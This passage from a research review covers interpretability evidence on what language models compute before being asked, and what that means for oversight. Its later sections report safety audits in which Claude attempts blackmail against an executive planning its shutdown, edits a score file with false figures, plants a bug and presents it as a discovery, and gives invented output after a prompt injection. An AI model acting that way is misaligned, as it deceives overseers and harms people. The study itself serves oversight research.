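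*Encoder-Decoder Gemma* (2025) estimates the effect of the mask in models with one part that reads the prompt and another that writes the answer. Applying the mask to the reading part, so that each token could use information only from earlier tokens, lowered average scores by 4.1 points after the initial training and by 4.7 after instruction tuning.

These figures don't isolate the effect of the question, because two-way attention also lets words in the text draw on later words in the text. *Sequence Repetition Enhances Token Embeddings and Improves Sequence Labeling* (2026) found that models got better at labelling individual words with each additional copy of a text, even though that task has no question after the text. Researchers could measure the question's effect by training a two-way model with the text sometimes blocked from attending to the question, then comparing the model's accuracy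 with and without the block.

### Discarding stored states before the question

A transformer stores keys and values for every token in a KV cache, which can take up more memory than the model itself when the text is long. Many methods shrink the cache by keeping the entries that matter most for the current question. Others must choose which entries to keep before any question arrives, which tests how much of the cache is needed to answer questions that aren't known in advance.

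In *KVzip*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) choose which cache entries to keep by testing which ones the model needs to reproduce the text. After the model has read a text, they give it an instruction to repeat the text, followed by the text itself. They record the highest attention score each entry receives during this pass and discard the entries with the lowest scores. On most of their 12 tests, models kept nearly all their accuracy with about 30% of the cache.

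Methods that use the question to choose which cache entries to keep can keep fewer of them, but those entries work poorly for other questions. SnapKV, one such method, was accurate when it compressed the cache afresh for each question about a passage, but its accuracy fell sharply when later questions had to reuse the cache compressed for the first. Kim and colleagues also found that the model used different entries to answer two questions about the same passage, while the entries it needed to reproduce the passage included most of those it used for both questions.

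Newer methods try to choose what to keep in the cache without reprocessing the whole text, because *EchoPress* (2026) found that KVzip's compression takes more than twice as long as the original reading. *KV²* (Wesch, Liu and Niehues, 2026) reprocesses only the most informative tokens. With 2% of the cache, it scored more than 40 points higher than the next best method on a test with texts of about 16,000 tokens.

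The accuracy that survives compression shows that the remaining states contain enough information to answer many different questions, but not that the model has already answered any of them. A cache that holds the 14 and the 23 is enough to reproduce the ticket sentence and to work out the total later. Their sum, 37, adds no information to the cache, so measuring how much information a model keeps can't show whether it has done the addition. The notes that models write in sleep-time compute, by contrast, state results that the original text leaves implicit.

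KVzip's success is weak evidence that models don't rely heavily on separately stored answers. Reproducing the sentence doesn't require the total, so KVzip should give a low score to an entry that held only the total, 37, and remove it. Yet on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy barely fell until KVzip had removed more than 70% of the entries. The evidence is weak because the same entry could hold both a figure and the total, and a model that writes out its reasoning can add the figures again.

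One example suggests that a cache can also hold something that affects behaviour but isn't needed to reproduce the text. Kim and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B a text containing a person's phone number and then asked for the number. The model refused to provide personal contact information when it had the full cache, but gave the number when it had only 40% of it. The discarded entries may have included a judgement, made before the question, that the number was private. Or they may have contributed to the refusal in a more general way, and one example isn't enough to tell which.

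## What models prepare about their own coming output

A model asked for a poem may work out the poem's last word before it starts the final line. This is advance computation, though it is not strictly unrequested, because someone has asked for the poem. Researchers can compare what they find in the model's state with what it goes on to write. Models also seem to work out some words and answers that they never write, and these are closer to answers to questions nobody has asked.

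### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

The best-known example comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024. Researchers gave it the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". At the line break, before the model wrote the second line, its state contained features for "rabbit" and "habit". *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) recounts that when the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model more often ended the line with another rhyme. One such line was "His hunger was a powerful habit", in which the words before the rhyme also changed.

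The researchers also inserted a feature for "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems. The model ended its line with that word 70% of the time, even when the word didn't rhyme. In the carrot poem, such changes had an effect only when made at the line break.

The 70% figure shows that the model uses a word feature when one is present at the line break, but it doesn't measure how often the model puts one there itself. The researchers found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined. In the others, their tool may have missed the features, or the model may have chosen the rhyme later. When the model ends the line with "rabbit", it has also derived "habit" without ever writing it.

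### Decoding a predictable future

A probe may be able to predict a later word just because the text is predictable. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* gives the example of a model that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably read many of the coming numbers from its state, though the task requires no preparation. The paper therefore looks for two causal effects:

- Forward planning: something in the model's state causes it to write a particular word at least two tokens later.
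- Backward planning: the same thing causes the model to write words that lead up to that word.

In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a representation of Austin at "Texas" might cause the model to write "Austin" later without affecting its choice of "is". This would be forward planning only. It would still count as advance computation if the state at "Texas" held the result, not just the information needed to compute it.

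Rhymes often fail to meet that condition. Maar and colleagues tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They averaged a model's states at the last word of lines that rhyme with "pain", subtracted the average for lines that rhyme with "sick", and added the difference to the model's state at the end of a new line that rhymed with "sick". In nearly all the models, the next line then rhymed with "pain" about as often as the model normally produces a rhyme. But the sound of the first line's last word is an ingredient, so the same change would work on a model that retrieves that sound only when it produces the rhyme, just as changing the 14 in the ticket sentence would change a total that the model adds up later.

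Another of their tests shows that the rhyme also influences earlier words in the line. They deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model fill in the missing word. Even without the first line, every model produced a word with the original rhyme more often than chance. When the researchers had steered a model to a new rhyme as it wrote the second line, the filled-in word matched the new rhyme to a similar degree, so the topic of the first line can't be the whole explanation. However, the model may retrieve the rhyme only shortly before using it. In Gemma2 9B, two attention heads account for most of the effect in the examples studied, and they usually affect the choice of words towards the end of the line.

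Ma and Rui (2026) tested the line break directly in *Where's the Plan?*, using both probes and state replacement. In the largest Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models they tested, probes at the line break predicted the coming rhyme word much better than probes at the first word of the new line. In ordinary text, probes used to predict eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies, so rhymes are unusually easy to read in advance.

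Ma and Rui then replaced the state at the line break with one from a poem with a different rhyme. At the best layer, Gemma-3-27B switched to the new rhyme 63% of the time. Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B almost never did, but they switched readily when the researchers replaced the state at the last word instead. The objection is therefore right about these two models, which take the rhyme from the last word even though it is readable at the line break.

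Even Gemma-3-27B may not have selected a word by the line break. Five of its attention heads copy information there from the last word of the first line, and this route accounts for about 90% of the effect. The model may therefore represent only the sound "-ight" at the line break, not a specific word such as "night". Replacing either would change the rhyme, so the effect doesn't distinguish between them. The Haiku experiment is better evidence that a model selects a specific word in advance, because "green" was often unrelated to the first line's sound.

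The studies disagree about backward planning in Qwen-3. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* reports that the larger models, when steered, switched to a new rhyme about 40% of the time, but that the words before the new rhyme suited it no better than the original words had. Maar and colleagues found that those words did favour the new rhyme. The results may differ because Maar and colleagues removed the first line before testing the second. The other study kept the first line, which could still determine the rhyme and hide a small contribution from the words in between.

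### Words that depend on the next word

Some of the clearest evidence that models compute ahead concerns only the word after next. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it writes "accountant". *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* identified features for the coming noun in Qwen-3 models. Setting these features to zero made a correct "an" less likely. In cases where the model had wrongly preferred "a", multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely, while boosting random features didn't help. The changes barely affected cases where "a" was correct, probably because "a" is the default.

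The model seems to go through an intermediate step from the noun "accountant" to the article "an". The changes had a much weaker effect when they were prevented from affecting any other features, which would be unexpected if the effect came only from a resemblance between the two words' vectors.

A similar task requires arithmetic. After "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", the model needs the difference, 1, to choose between "is" and "are". Models with fewer than 14 billion parameters could do the subtraction, but they produced phrases such as "there are 1 dog". A model that can calculate a number therefore doesn't necessarily do so even one word before writing it.

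### How far ahead models prepare

Most studies find that models prepare only a few words ahead. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026), a probe's top five predictions included the right token more than half the time only for the next two steps of a model's written reasoning. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) also found that the signal weakened sharply with distance, although it grew stronger as the model wrote more.

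How far ahead a model prepares also depends on what the task rewards. In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers either to continue sentences from an artificial grammar or to find a path between two points in a network. They compressed the models' states into a limited set of codes and measured mutual information, which is how much knowing one code reduces uncertainty about another. The mutual information between the prompt's states and the model's later states fell to about a fifth within ten tokens on the grammar task, but stayed high over the whole route on the path task. On short paths, the states carried more information about the second intermediate point than about the first, as if the model had worked backwards from the goal.

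Each network had two correct paths and one decoy, with no intermediate points in common. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues took the cases in which the model found a correct path and calculated

ratio = information about the other correct path ÷ information about the decoy

For models trained in the ordinary way, the ratio was 7.6 on short paths, where they found a correct path 92% of the time, and 1.45 on long paths, where they found one 60% of the time. The states therefore held more information about a correct path the model didn't take than about a wrong one. This may be a by-product of the search, since a model that works backwards from the goal would mark points on both correct paths before settling on one. If so, the model still computed something its answer didn't use. The researchers didn't change these states to test their effects, and they had trained the models specifically to find paths.

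A probe that detects which of two options the model will choose may also identify the unchosen one by elimination. The decoy in the path experiment helps with this problem, because the chosen path rules out the same points for the decoy as for the other correct path.

In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) designed a stricter test using pairs of simple worlds. In both worlds of a pair, the model makes the same choice and has exactly the same states for the two remaining options, but a different one of those options leads onward in each world. A decoder that relies only on the choice and those states has to give the same answer for both worlds, so it can't be right more than half the time. The probe was right 52.1% of the time, which is not reliably better than guessing. The probe may have missed representations of unchosen futures, so Sion doesn't conclude that the model has none. But the result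 shows how much a claim about unchosen options can depend on the controls.

### Estimates that nobody requested

Probes of a model's internal state at the end of a prompt can predict, to some extent, how long the answer will be and whether it will be right. If the model is estimating these things, it is doing so unasked, since the user requested only the answer.

Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026), in *How Much is Left?*, trained linear probes to predict the length of a model's response before it began. For Llama-3.1-8B on school mathematics problems, the average error was 42 tokens, compared with 59 for always guessing the median length. Repeated answers to the same problem varied by about 30 to 35 tokens, so even the best possible prediction from the prompt would have substantial errors. A simple model that used only the prompt's length and wording achieved half of the probe's improvement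 over the median guess. At least that half can be explained without the language model estimating its response length, and the rest could reflect how hard the problem is.

The probe's estimate of the remaining length rose by 73 tokens on average when Qwen3-4B wrote "Wait", usually a sign that it was about to correct itself, compared with a fall of 0.7 at similar positions elsewhere. The comparison didn't control for the word itself, so the probe may simply respond to "Wait". For Llama-3.1-8B, Merzouk and colleagues also found that pushing the state along the probe's direction made responses longer or shorter. The direction therefore affects length, but it could do so by making the model more or less thorough, without being a count of the tokens to come.

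Other probes predict whether a model will answer a question correctly. In models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, a probe trained on trivia questions also worked on other factual questions, and it predicted success better than the models' own stated confidence. It did poorly on questions that required mathematical reasoning. Its score was strongly related to whether a model replied "I don't know". One explanation is that the probe detects how familiar the model is with the subject, which would help predict whether it will recall a fact correctly, but not whether it will make a mistake halfway through a calculation.

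*Emergent Response Planning in LLM* (Dong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) covers the widest range of features. Its probes used the model's state at the end of the prompt to predict response length, the number of reasoning steps, which animal would appear in a story, and which multiple-choice answer would follow an explanation. They also predicted whether an answer would be correct and whether the model's stance on a factual claim would match the truth. All the probes did better than guessing and kept some of their accuracy on different datasets.

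When asked to estimate the length of their own responses, the models did much worse than the probes. The models may have made an estimate they couldn't report, or the probes may have relied on other information in the prompt. Dong and colleagues also used probes with a hidden layer, which are less selective, and didn't intervene on the states. Their results show that an animal or a length can be decoded from the states, but not that the models had chosen it in advance.

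### Answers that precede the written reasoning

If a model has settled on an answer before it writes out its reasoning, the reasoning may not be what produced the answer. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* found that how well probes could predict the answer before the reasoning began depended on the task. For judging whether a statement contained an anachronism or whether a behaviour was socially acceptable, the probes ranked a random question the model would answer yes above a random one it would answer no at least 98% of the time. For logical deduction, the figure was only 69% to 88%. Written reasoning was also most useful for logical deduction, where it raised Gemma 2 9B's accuracy from 65% to 90%.

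The researchers also replaced the written reasoning with an ellipsis. In 18 of 20 combinations of model and task, this changed no more than a fifth of the answers, so the models could usually reach the same answer without the written reasoning, though they may have worked it out after the ellipsis. Steering along the probe's direction changed many answers, and some models then invented facts to fit, such as that Lionel Messi plays basketball. But the researchers steered at every token of the response, including the answer, so the steering may have changed the final choice whether or not the model had made one at the start. The researchers suggest that the direction represents a general idea such as "implausible" rather than "my answer is no".

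Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, measured when an answer settles during a response. Qwen3-4B had to write five lines and finish with a verdict, for example on whether the sum of four numbers was even. At every token, they calculated

δ = log(probability of the verdict yes) − log(probability of the verdict no)

The answer counted as settled once δ favoured the eventual verdict by at least 2 (about 88% confidence) and didn't switch sides again. This happened 17 to 31 tokens before the verdict appeared. In the main task, the model had written about 26 tokens by then, so the answer wasn't settled before the response began. In another task, which compared two sums, the answer settled after about five tokens. The measure tracked the model's eventual verdict even when that verdict was wrong.

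Scoring a verdict early is similar to interrupting the model to ask for one, so the model might work out the answer only then. A linear probe could predict δ closely from the state at the current token, which is evidence against this. But when Zhang and colleagues changed that state, they could shift δ without reliably changing the answer the model went on to write.

In *MicroLens*, Zahedi, Zhu and Wu (2026) compared four types of question that Gemma-3-4B answered with step-by-step reasoning. They used two lenses, which turn a model's internal states into words. The logit lens applies the model's own output step to earlier layers, and the Jacobian lens first adjusts for what later layers usually do. The table gives the share of correctly answered questions whose answer was a lens's top word somewhere in the prompt, before any reasoning.

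| Type of question | Logit lens | Jacobian lens | A plausible wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling one fact | 89% | 92% | At most 5% |
| Combining two facts | 39% | 43% | At most 5% |
| Several steps in a row | 53% | 63% | At most 5% |
| Putting objects in order | 7% | 5% | 16–20% |

The model thus often had the answer early when it needed one fact, but not when it had to use clues to arrange several objects. This fits the weaker results for logical deduction in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, and the results of Kudo and colleagues, whose probes read few values that took more than one step to work out. Longer calculations may need the extra passes through the layers that written reasoning provides.

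Zahedi and colleagues didn't test whether the model used these early answers. In a separate experiment on cities and capitals, they found the same gap as Merin between the information they could read and the information the model used. For "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", they could read "Texas" both at "Dallas" and at the last token. Swapping in another state at the city's name changed the answer to match for 92% of US pairs, but doing so at the last token changed it for at most 8%.

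They propose the same kind of swap for answers that are readable before the reasoning. Researchers could replace an early answer in the question's tokens and let the model write its reasoning and final answer as usual. If the final answer changed to match, the model had used the early answer, perhaps by writing different reasoning. They could then repeat the swap, but keep the model's original written reasoning and let it write only the final answer. If the final answer still changed, the early answer must have influenced it without going through the written reasoning.

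## Unrequested judgements found by open-ended activation readers

A probe can find only what its designer thought to look for, and nobody has a list of the questions a model might answer without being asked. An activation reader puts an internal state into words and doesn't need a researcher to choose a fact in advance, so it can reveal judgements that nobody expected.

### The Jacobian lens

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens, which Zahedi and colleagues also used. The lens lists the words that a state makes the model more likely to output, immediately or later in the text.

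Suppose someone changes the state at token t in layer ℓ very slightly. The change passes through the remaining layers and alters the final states at that token and at later ones. A Jacobian is a matrix that gives the size of these effects. The lens averages them over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each:

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t) over texts and positions, with t′ ≥ t

To read a state, a researcher multiplies it by this matrix and applies the model's usual output step:

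word probabilities = softmax(W · norm(J(ℓ) · h(ℓ)))

Here norm rescales the vector, W gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The researcher then looks at the most probable tokens.

The averaging matters because a state that represents France can lead to "Paris" in one text and "French" in another. Over many texts, the most consistent effect should be a tendency to say "France". A high rank for a word therefore means that the state generally makes the model more likely to say it, even if the model isn't about to say it now.

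*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) contains three responses to this work. In one, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind points out that most of the lens's measured advantage over the simpler logit lens comes from including later tokens. This makes the lens well suited to finding results that a model might need only after a question arrives.

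### What the lens finds while Claude reads

In one example from Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), the prompt asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to read code containing a bug that nobody had pointed out. The lens's words included "ERROR". People who show code to a chatbot often want to know whether it works, even when they don't ask for it to be checked, so training gives a model good reason to look for faults before anyone mentions them.

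In another example, Claude read the amino acid sequence of a fluorescent protein, written as letters, and the lens gave words for the protein's function. The next token was another letter of the sequence, so Claude wasn't about to name the function. Recognizing the protein could still help it continue the sequence if that protein had appeared often in its training data. The function may then be a breadcrumb in Wu and colleagues' sense.

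A third example involves a prompt injection, which is text planted in a model's reading material to manipulate it. An automated auditor told Claude Opus 4.5 to search for whatever it was curious about. Claude searched for interpretability research, and the auditor returned invented results alleging that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team and released unsafe models. Nobody had asked whether the results were genuine, but partway through them the lens's top words included "fake", "injection", "fraud" and "poison". Claude's reply showed no sign of this suspicion. It ignored the results and described invented progress in interpretability.

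The best-controlled example is a message from a user who has taken Tylenol, a painkiller, and reports that "all my pain is gone". The dose is either 1,000 milligrams, which is normal, or 8,000, which is dangerous. Gurnee and colleagues read the model's state at the word "is", well before the user's request. The top words were "safely", "safe" and "maximum" for the smaller dose, and "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING" for the larger one. The subject of the message can't explain the difference, because only the dose changed. Nor can the request, because the causal mask prevents later text from affecting the state at "is".

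The reading doesn't show whether the model had concluded that this user was in danger or only associates 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol with warnings. Psychologists had the same difficulty telling conclusions from associations when they studied trait inferences.

The readings showed no such warning in the model's original version, before Anthropic trained it as an assistant. At the same word, its top readings were "pain", "now" and "feels" for both doses. Gurnee and colleagues found a similar difference in nine messages that mentioned a recent death while asking for practical help, and in ten where the user described something hazardous, such as sanding old paint without a respirator. Words like "sorry" or "toxic" ranked at or near the top while the trained model was still reading the message. In the original version, they usually ranked that high only during the reply, even though the two versions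 gave similar replies.

This is some of the first evidence that training on conversations increases unrequested computation. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that once the model no longer has to predict the user's words, it can use its states at those words to prepare for the reply. Waldis and colleagues found little difference between tuned and untuned models at a text's tokens, but they tested judgements such as grammar, which rarely affect a reply unless the user asks about them. The evidence for an increase comes from two small sets of messages, which the researchers chose as likely to provoke a reaction. They also used the best rank anywhere in the user's message, including the request itself.

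Later steps can use words like these. In one experiment, the researchers told Claude that someone might have planted a thought in its internal state, and asked what it noticed. They added the lens's direction for a word such as "lightning" to the states at the user's message. Claude named the planted word in most trials, and the change did not make it say the word elsewhere in its reply. But the researchers had planted the word, so this doesn't show that the model uses judgements it forms itself. Stronger evidence that it does comes from safety tests in which removing words such as "fictional" changed what Claude did.

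### Facts and doubts that arise early

Nanda expects models to look up many facts before they need them. In the sentence "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", for example, the model combines the two names at "Jordan" and retrieves what it has learned about the player, including "basketball" and "Chicago". Only the later words show that the sentence needs the sport. This is a modest kind of advance computation, because the model retrieves the facts from its weights instead of deriving them from the text. But the facts can help with many possible continuations, and the break-even rule favours such results.

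Similarly, after Claude had read eight animals in a list, most of the lens's top words were animals, including some that hadn't appeared yet. The volunteers tested by Alba and colleagues also registered categories that nobody had named. A language model can use the category immediately to help predict the next item.

Nanda and two junior researchers also applied the lens to Qwen3.6-27B, whose vocabulary contains single Chinese tokens for whole phrases. Tokens meaning "what does it mean" and "this sentence" tended to appear at the end of ambiguous text. One example, the line "the drummer boy marched in line," followed by a line break, could be prose or verse. Words for "song" or "poem" appeared shortly afterwards. When the researchers added text that made the genre clear, the tokens about meaning became much rarer.

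To test whether the model used these tokens, the researchers subtracted the corresponding directions from its states. Given "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat", the unchanged model recognized the pun. After the subtraction, one of its replies praised eggs as a healthy breakfast. The model also recognized puns, rhymes and requests for wordplay less often overall. It may have noticed, without being asked, that it needed to work out what kind of text it had. But the researchers used only two prompts of each type, chosen for their strong readings. Changing any single position had no effect, and removing the directions instead of subtracting extra amounts had little effect. Nanda calls the results preliminary.

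### What does not become a word

The lens captures only a small part of what a model represents, but this part has a large effect on what the model can report. At a typical position in the middle layers, about 25 of the lens's words are active above chance, and together they account for at most a tenth of the variation in the model's state. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude to think of something, such as a sport, and then name it. They split the model's representation of each item into a part made up of the lens's directions, with 6 to 7% of the variance, and a remainder. Swapping the lens part for that of another item put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainder.

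The researchers then removed the ten strongest words at every position, across a range of layers, but kept words that the model was about to output. Claude still wrote fluently, and it could classify sentiment, judge whether sentences were grammatical, answer multiple-choice questions and find answers in a passage about as well as before. Its accuracy on questions that require two linked facts fell to near zero when words were removed over the widest range of layers. Its summaries and sonnets became worse than those of Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. The removal harmed its performance on school mathematics much less when it could write out its steps, presumably because the text then held the intermediate results.

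A model can therefore judge grammar without much help from these words, and the lens may never show the judgements that the probes of Waldis and colleagues detected. An experiment with pairs of questions also suggests this. The researchers gave Claude the same passage after asking it either to predict the next word or to name a property of the text, such as the part of speech that should come next. When Claude had to predict the word, it correctly produced an adjective, but "adjective" was not among the lens's top ten words at any position in the passage. When it had to name the part of speech, "adjective" appeared at three positions. The published examples for tense, dialect, register, tone and grammatical number follow much the same pattern.

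Claude has to track how many characters each line contains to continue a passage with line breaks in the right places. In 11 passages, numbers almost never appeared in the lens when Claude only had to continue the text, and changing the lens's numbers didn't move the line breaks. When Claude was asked for the count, the numbers appeared, and changing them changed the answer. Claude had been using the count to place the line breaks, but in a form that the lens didn't read.

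Other information appears whether or not the task needs it. When Claude read a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often whether Claude had to name the language or continue the text. Replacing it with "French" changed the language Claude named and changed its choice of a famous author from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but Claude still continued the passage in Spanish. A word can therefore appear in the lens without affecting the current task. Similarly, Merin found that a country was readable at positions where the model wasn't using it.

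Gurnee and colleagues compare the words in the lens with conscious access in people. They draw on global workspace theory, which holds that people become conscious of information when the brain makes it widely available for reasoning and report. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory, see close parallels in their part of the commentary. They consider the words "fake" and "fraud" during the invented search results to be covert thoughts, which the model could have reported but didn't. The character count resembles the routine processing that people do without awareness, except that Claude could make the count reportable when a question required it.

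Dehaene and Naccache also warn that a system that can report a result can't necessarily report how it reached it. People often invent explanations for their own choices, and earlier Anthropic research found that a model's account of how it adds has little to do with how it gets the sum. They also note that, unlike the brain, a transformer has no loops that keep a thought active, and its attention can return to any earlier token. A result that has disappeared from the lens may therefore still be available at the position where the model computed it.

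### Readers that write descriptions

A list of single words can be hard to interpret. A natural language autoencoder, which Anthropic introduced in May 2026, writes a description of a state instead. It has two parts that researchers train together. One turns the state into text, and the other tries to rebuild the state from that text alone. The training rewards descriptions that make the rebuilt state more accurate. Researchers don't ask it about a particular fact, so the description can include a judgement they hadn't considered.

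The autoencoder's developers tested whether its descriptions could detect a model's unspoken belief that it was taking part in a test. The descriptions mentioned such a belief less often when the developers rewrote the prompts to look more like ordinary use. Gurnee and colleagues then compared the autoencoder with the Jacobian lens on audit conversations with Claude Opus 4.6. The descriptions flagged an unspoken belief that it was being tested at 198 of roughly 94,000 points where the model was about to reply, or 0.2%. A simple score based on the lens's readings for "fictional" and "simulation" ranked a random flagged point above a random unflagged one 85% of the time. The tools seem to detect something in common, though they could share some errors.

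The autoencoder and the lens gave different results for a user who wrote in English about drinking vodka at three in the morning and received a reply in Russian. The autoencoder's descriptions indicated that the model took the user to be Russian from the start of the message, before the word "vodka". The lens gave no Russian words there. Because of the causal mask, the early states can't have drawn on the later word, so the descriptions may have picked up a real guess about the user that the lens's single words couldn't capture. They may also have included a guess that the autoencoder added. The Russian reply shows that the model eventually made some connection between the user and Russian, but it doesn't show when.

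An activation oracle is a language model that receives another model's state and answers questions about it. Researchers train it on states for which they know the right answers. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes training oracles on a mixture of tasks, including classifying texts and predicting the words around a token. These oracles could recover facts that a model had learned in fine-tuning but that did not appear in the text it was reading.

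Gurnee and colleagues also built the oracle lens, which writes several short phrases and doesn't take questions. Its training rewards phrases whose directions, added together, reproduce as much of the state as possible. Just before the last line of a faulty function, it gave "delete keys while iterating" and "TypeError: dictionary changed". When the model continued from there, it wrote only the expected "return d", so the phrases were more than a forecast of the next few words. The second phrase named the wrong error, since Python raises a RuntimeError when a program changes the size of a dictionary while looping over it.

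### Who did the computing?

A tool that describes activations in words may add information that the activations don't contain. *Do Natural Language Descriptions of Model Activations Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that such tools could pass common tests without access to the states they were supposed to describe. In further experiments, the descriptions often reflected knowledge stored in the describing model rather than information in the other model's state. If a state contains traces of a loop and a deletion, a capable describing model can infer the bug itself. A linear probe that adds 14 and 23 creates the same problem, but a language model can make far more complicated inferences.

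Training a tool to rebuild the state discourages descriptions unrelated to it, but invented details can remain. The two parts of an autoencoder learn together, so the second can learn to use invented details in the first part's descriptions. In the oracle lens, the part that turns phrases back into directions stays fixed while the other part learns, which should make invented details less likely. But its phrases explain only about 31% of the variance in the states, after a statistical adjustment.

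This objection applies less to the Jacobian lens. It has no second language model, and researchers don't fit it to correct answers, so it can't infer a bug from a loop.

Asking an oracle a question makes it harder to tell whether the model had already computed the answer. If the oracle is given the state at the full stop of the ticket sentence and asked for the total, it can find the 14 and the 23 and add them itself. The researcher has then supplied the request that the experiment was meant to leave out. An open question, such as what the model has concluded so far, doesn't name the answer but still invites the oracle to draw conclusions. A useful check would be to give the oracle artificial states that contain only copies of the two numbers. If it still answered 37, its answer for the real state would not be evidence that the model had done the addition.

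### How much the examples can prove

Activation readers produce so many words that striking examples are easy to find. A 50-token prompt read at ten layers, with ten words per reading, gives 5,000 words, some of which may seem meaningful by chance. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that some readings make no sense to them. Nanda considers the lens useful for suggesting hypotheses but expects many false positives and would like data on how often they occur. His group's replication on Qwen reproduced the results on translation and spelling mistakes but not those on poetry and arithmetic, possibly because the model was weaker or the researchers had made errors.

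Comparisons like the one between the two doses of Tylenol are much more convincing, because the researchers searched both versions in the same way. These comparisons still don't show how often models make unrequested judgements. The figure of 0.2% covers one judgement in conversations designed to test a model, and it depends on the autoencoder's descriptions being right.

The lens also misses some concepts because it has only one direction for each token. It can show "blackmail" only as "black", and "photosynthesis" only as "phot". Gurnee and colleagues made a version with about 12,700 whole words, which found long words about as reliably as short ones, but researchers have to choose its vocabulary in advance. Useful concepts need not match any token, as researchers at Eleos AI (which studies the possible moral status of AI systems) and a colleague point out in another part of the commentary.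 For example, a model might have one representation for a dog that acts and another for a dog that is acted on. A list of words also doesn't show how they fit together. If "37" appeared after the ticket sentence, it could be the total or an unrelated association.

The best use of these tools may be to find questions for other methods to test. Researchers could run an activation reader on a random sample of texts and note the judgements that recur. For each one, they could write pairs of texts that differ only in the relevant detail, then use state replacement to see whether the judgement affects later answers. This would produce a list of candidate questions, which probes can't provide, but it would still omit anything the reader can't express.

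A test of the ticket sentence would have to compare the rank of 37 with the ranks of neighbouring numbers, because when Claude counted a line of 40 characters, the lens also listed 39, 41 and 43. If 37 did not appear, Claude might still have computed the sum, since it may handle small numbers outside the part of its state that the lens can read. In a test of simple facts about numbers, Gurnee and colleagues swapped one number's direction for another's at the standard strength, and the answer did not change to match in any of 48 trials.

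## Whether unrequested computation makes oversight harder

In most oversight of language models, a person or a second model reads the prompt, the written reasoning and the reply for signs of trouble. This reader misses anything that influenced the model's behaviour but does not appear in that text.

An unrequested result widens this gap only if it meets four conditions:

1. The model has computed the result, and hasn't merely stored what it would need to compute it.
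2. The result affects what the model does.
3. Neither the written reasoning nor the reply mentions it.
4. The model would have been more likely to mention it if someone had asked for it.

The fourth condition is needed because models also fail to report work that people do ask for. If a model computes that a document may be unreliable but would leave this out of its reply even when told to check the document, the lack of a request doesn't explain the omission.

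As a made-up example, suppose a model forms 100 unrequested judgements while reading a long file. Twenty affect its reply. The model doesn't mention eight of those 20, but would have mentioned five of the eight if someone had asked for them. Unrequested computation therefore adds five hidden influences, even though a probe might find all 100 judgements. No study seems to have measured all four numbers for the same judgements, so the evidence on each comes mostly from separate experiments.

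### Safety audits with the Jacobian lens

Anthropic's researchers have looked for unspoken judgements in safety tests of their own models. In one test in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 handles a company's email and learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down that day. The researchers read the model's internal states with the Jacobian lens.

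Before Claude had written anything, the lens gave "leverage" and "scandal" at the emails about the affair, and "survival" and "shutdown" at the announcement. It also gave "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt, although nobody had asked whether the situation was real. To test whether this recognition affected Claude's behavior, the researchers removed the directions for 28 words and word fragments, such as "fake", "scenario" and "simulation", from its internal states. They ran six versions of the prompt 30 times each.

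| | Unchanged model | Words removed |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning states that the scenario is a test | 71% | 3% |
| Model attempts blackmail | 0 of 180 runs | 13 of 180 runs |

Claude's recognition of the test therefore helped keep it from blackmail, which satisfies the second condition. Other factors also helped, because Claude still declined in 167 of the altered runs, often on the grounds that blackmail is wrong. The third condition mostly fails. The unchanged model wrote that it was in a test in 71% of runs, so anyone reading its reasoning would usually have known that it recognized the test. In the other runs, the recognition may have affected Claude's behavior without appearing in its reasoning, but the published totals don't show whether removing it made a difference there.

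In another audit, Claude Opus 4.5 received invented search results. This is a better example of silence, because the lens showed suspicion that Claude left out of its reply. The evidence is weakest for the second condition, that the suspicion led Claude to ignore the results. It consists of the lens's words and the reply, with no experiment like the one on blackmail. When the user then asked whether Claude had seen the results, the lens showed "honest" and "disclosure" at the question mark. This hints that Claude would have revealed its suspicion if asked directly, as the fourth condition requires.

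Audits of Claude Opus 4.6 found similar words while the model was misbehaving. In one case, the model was supposed to improve a system's performance score but instead edited the file containing the score. The lens showed "manipulation" as the model typed the false figures. In another, the model failed to find a bug, then planted one and presented it as a discovery. The lens showed "panic" when the model changed course. These readings help an auditor interpret the actions, but an overseer who could see the edits already had good reason for concern.

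### What models assume about the user

A fact about the user can help with almost any reply, so the break-even rule suggests that models should work out such facts early. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) extracted users' age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the internal state of an open-source chatbot. They designed a dashboard to make the chatbot more transparent to users.

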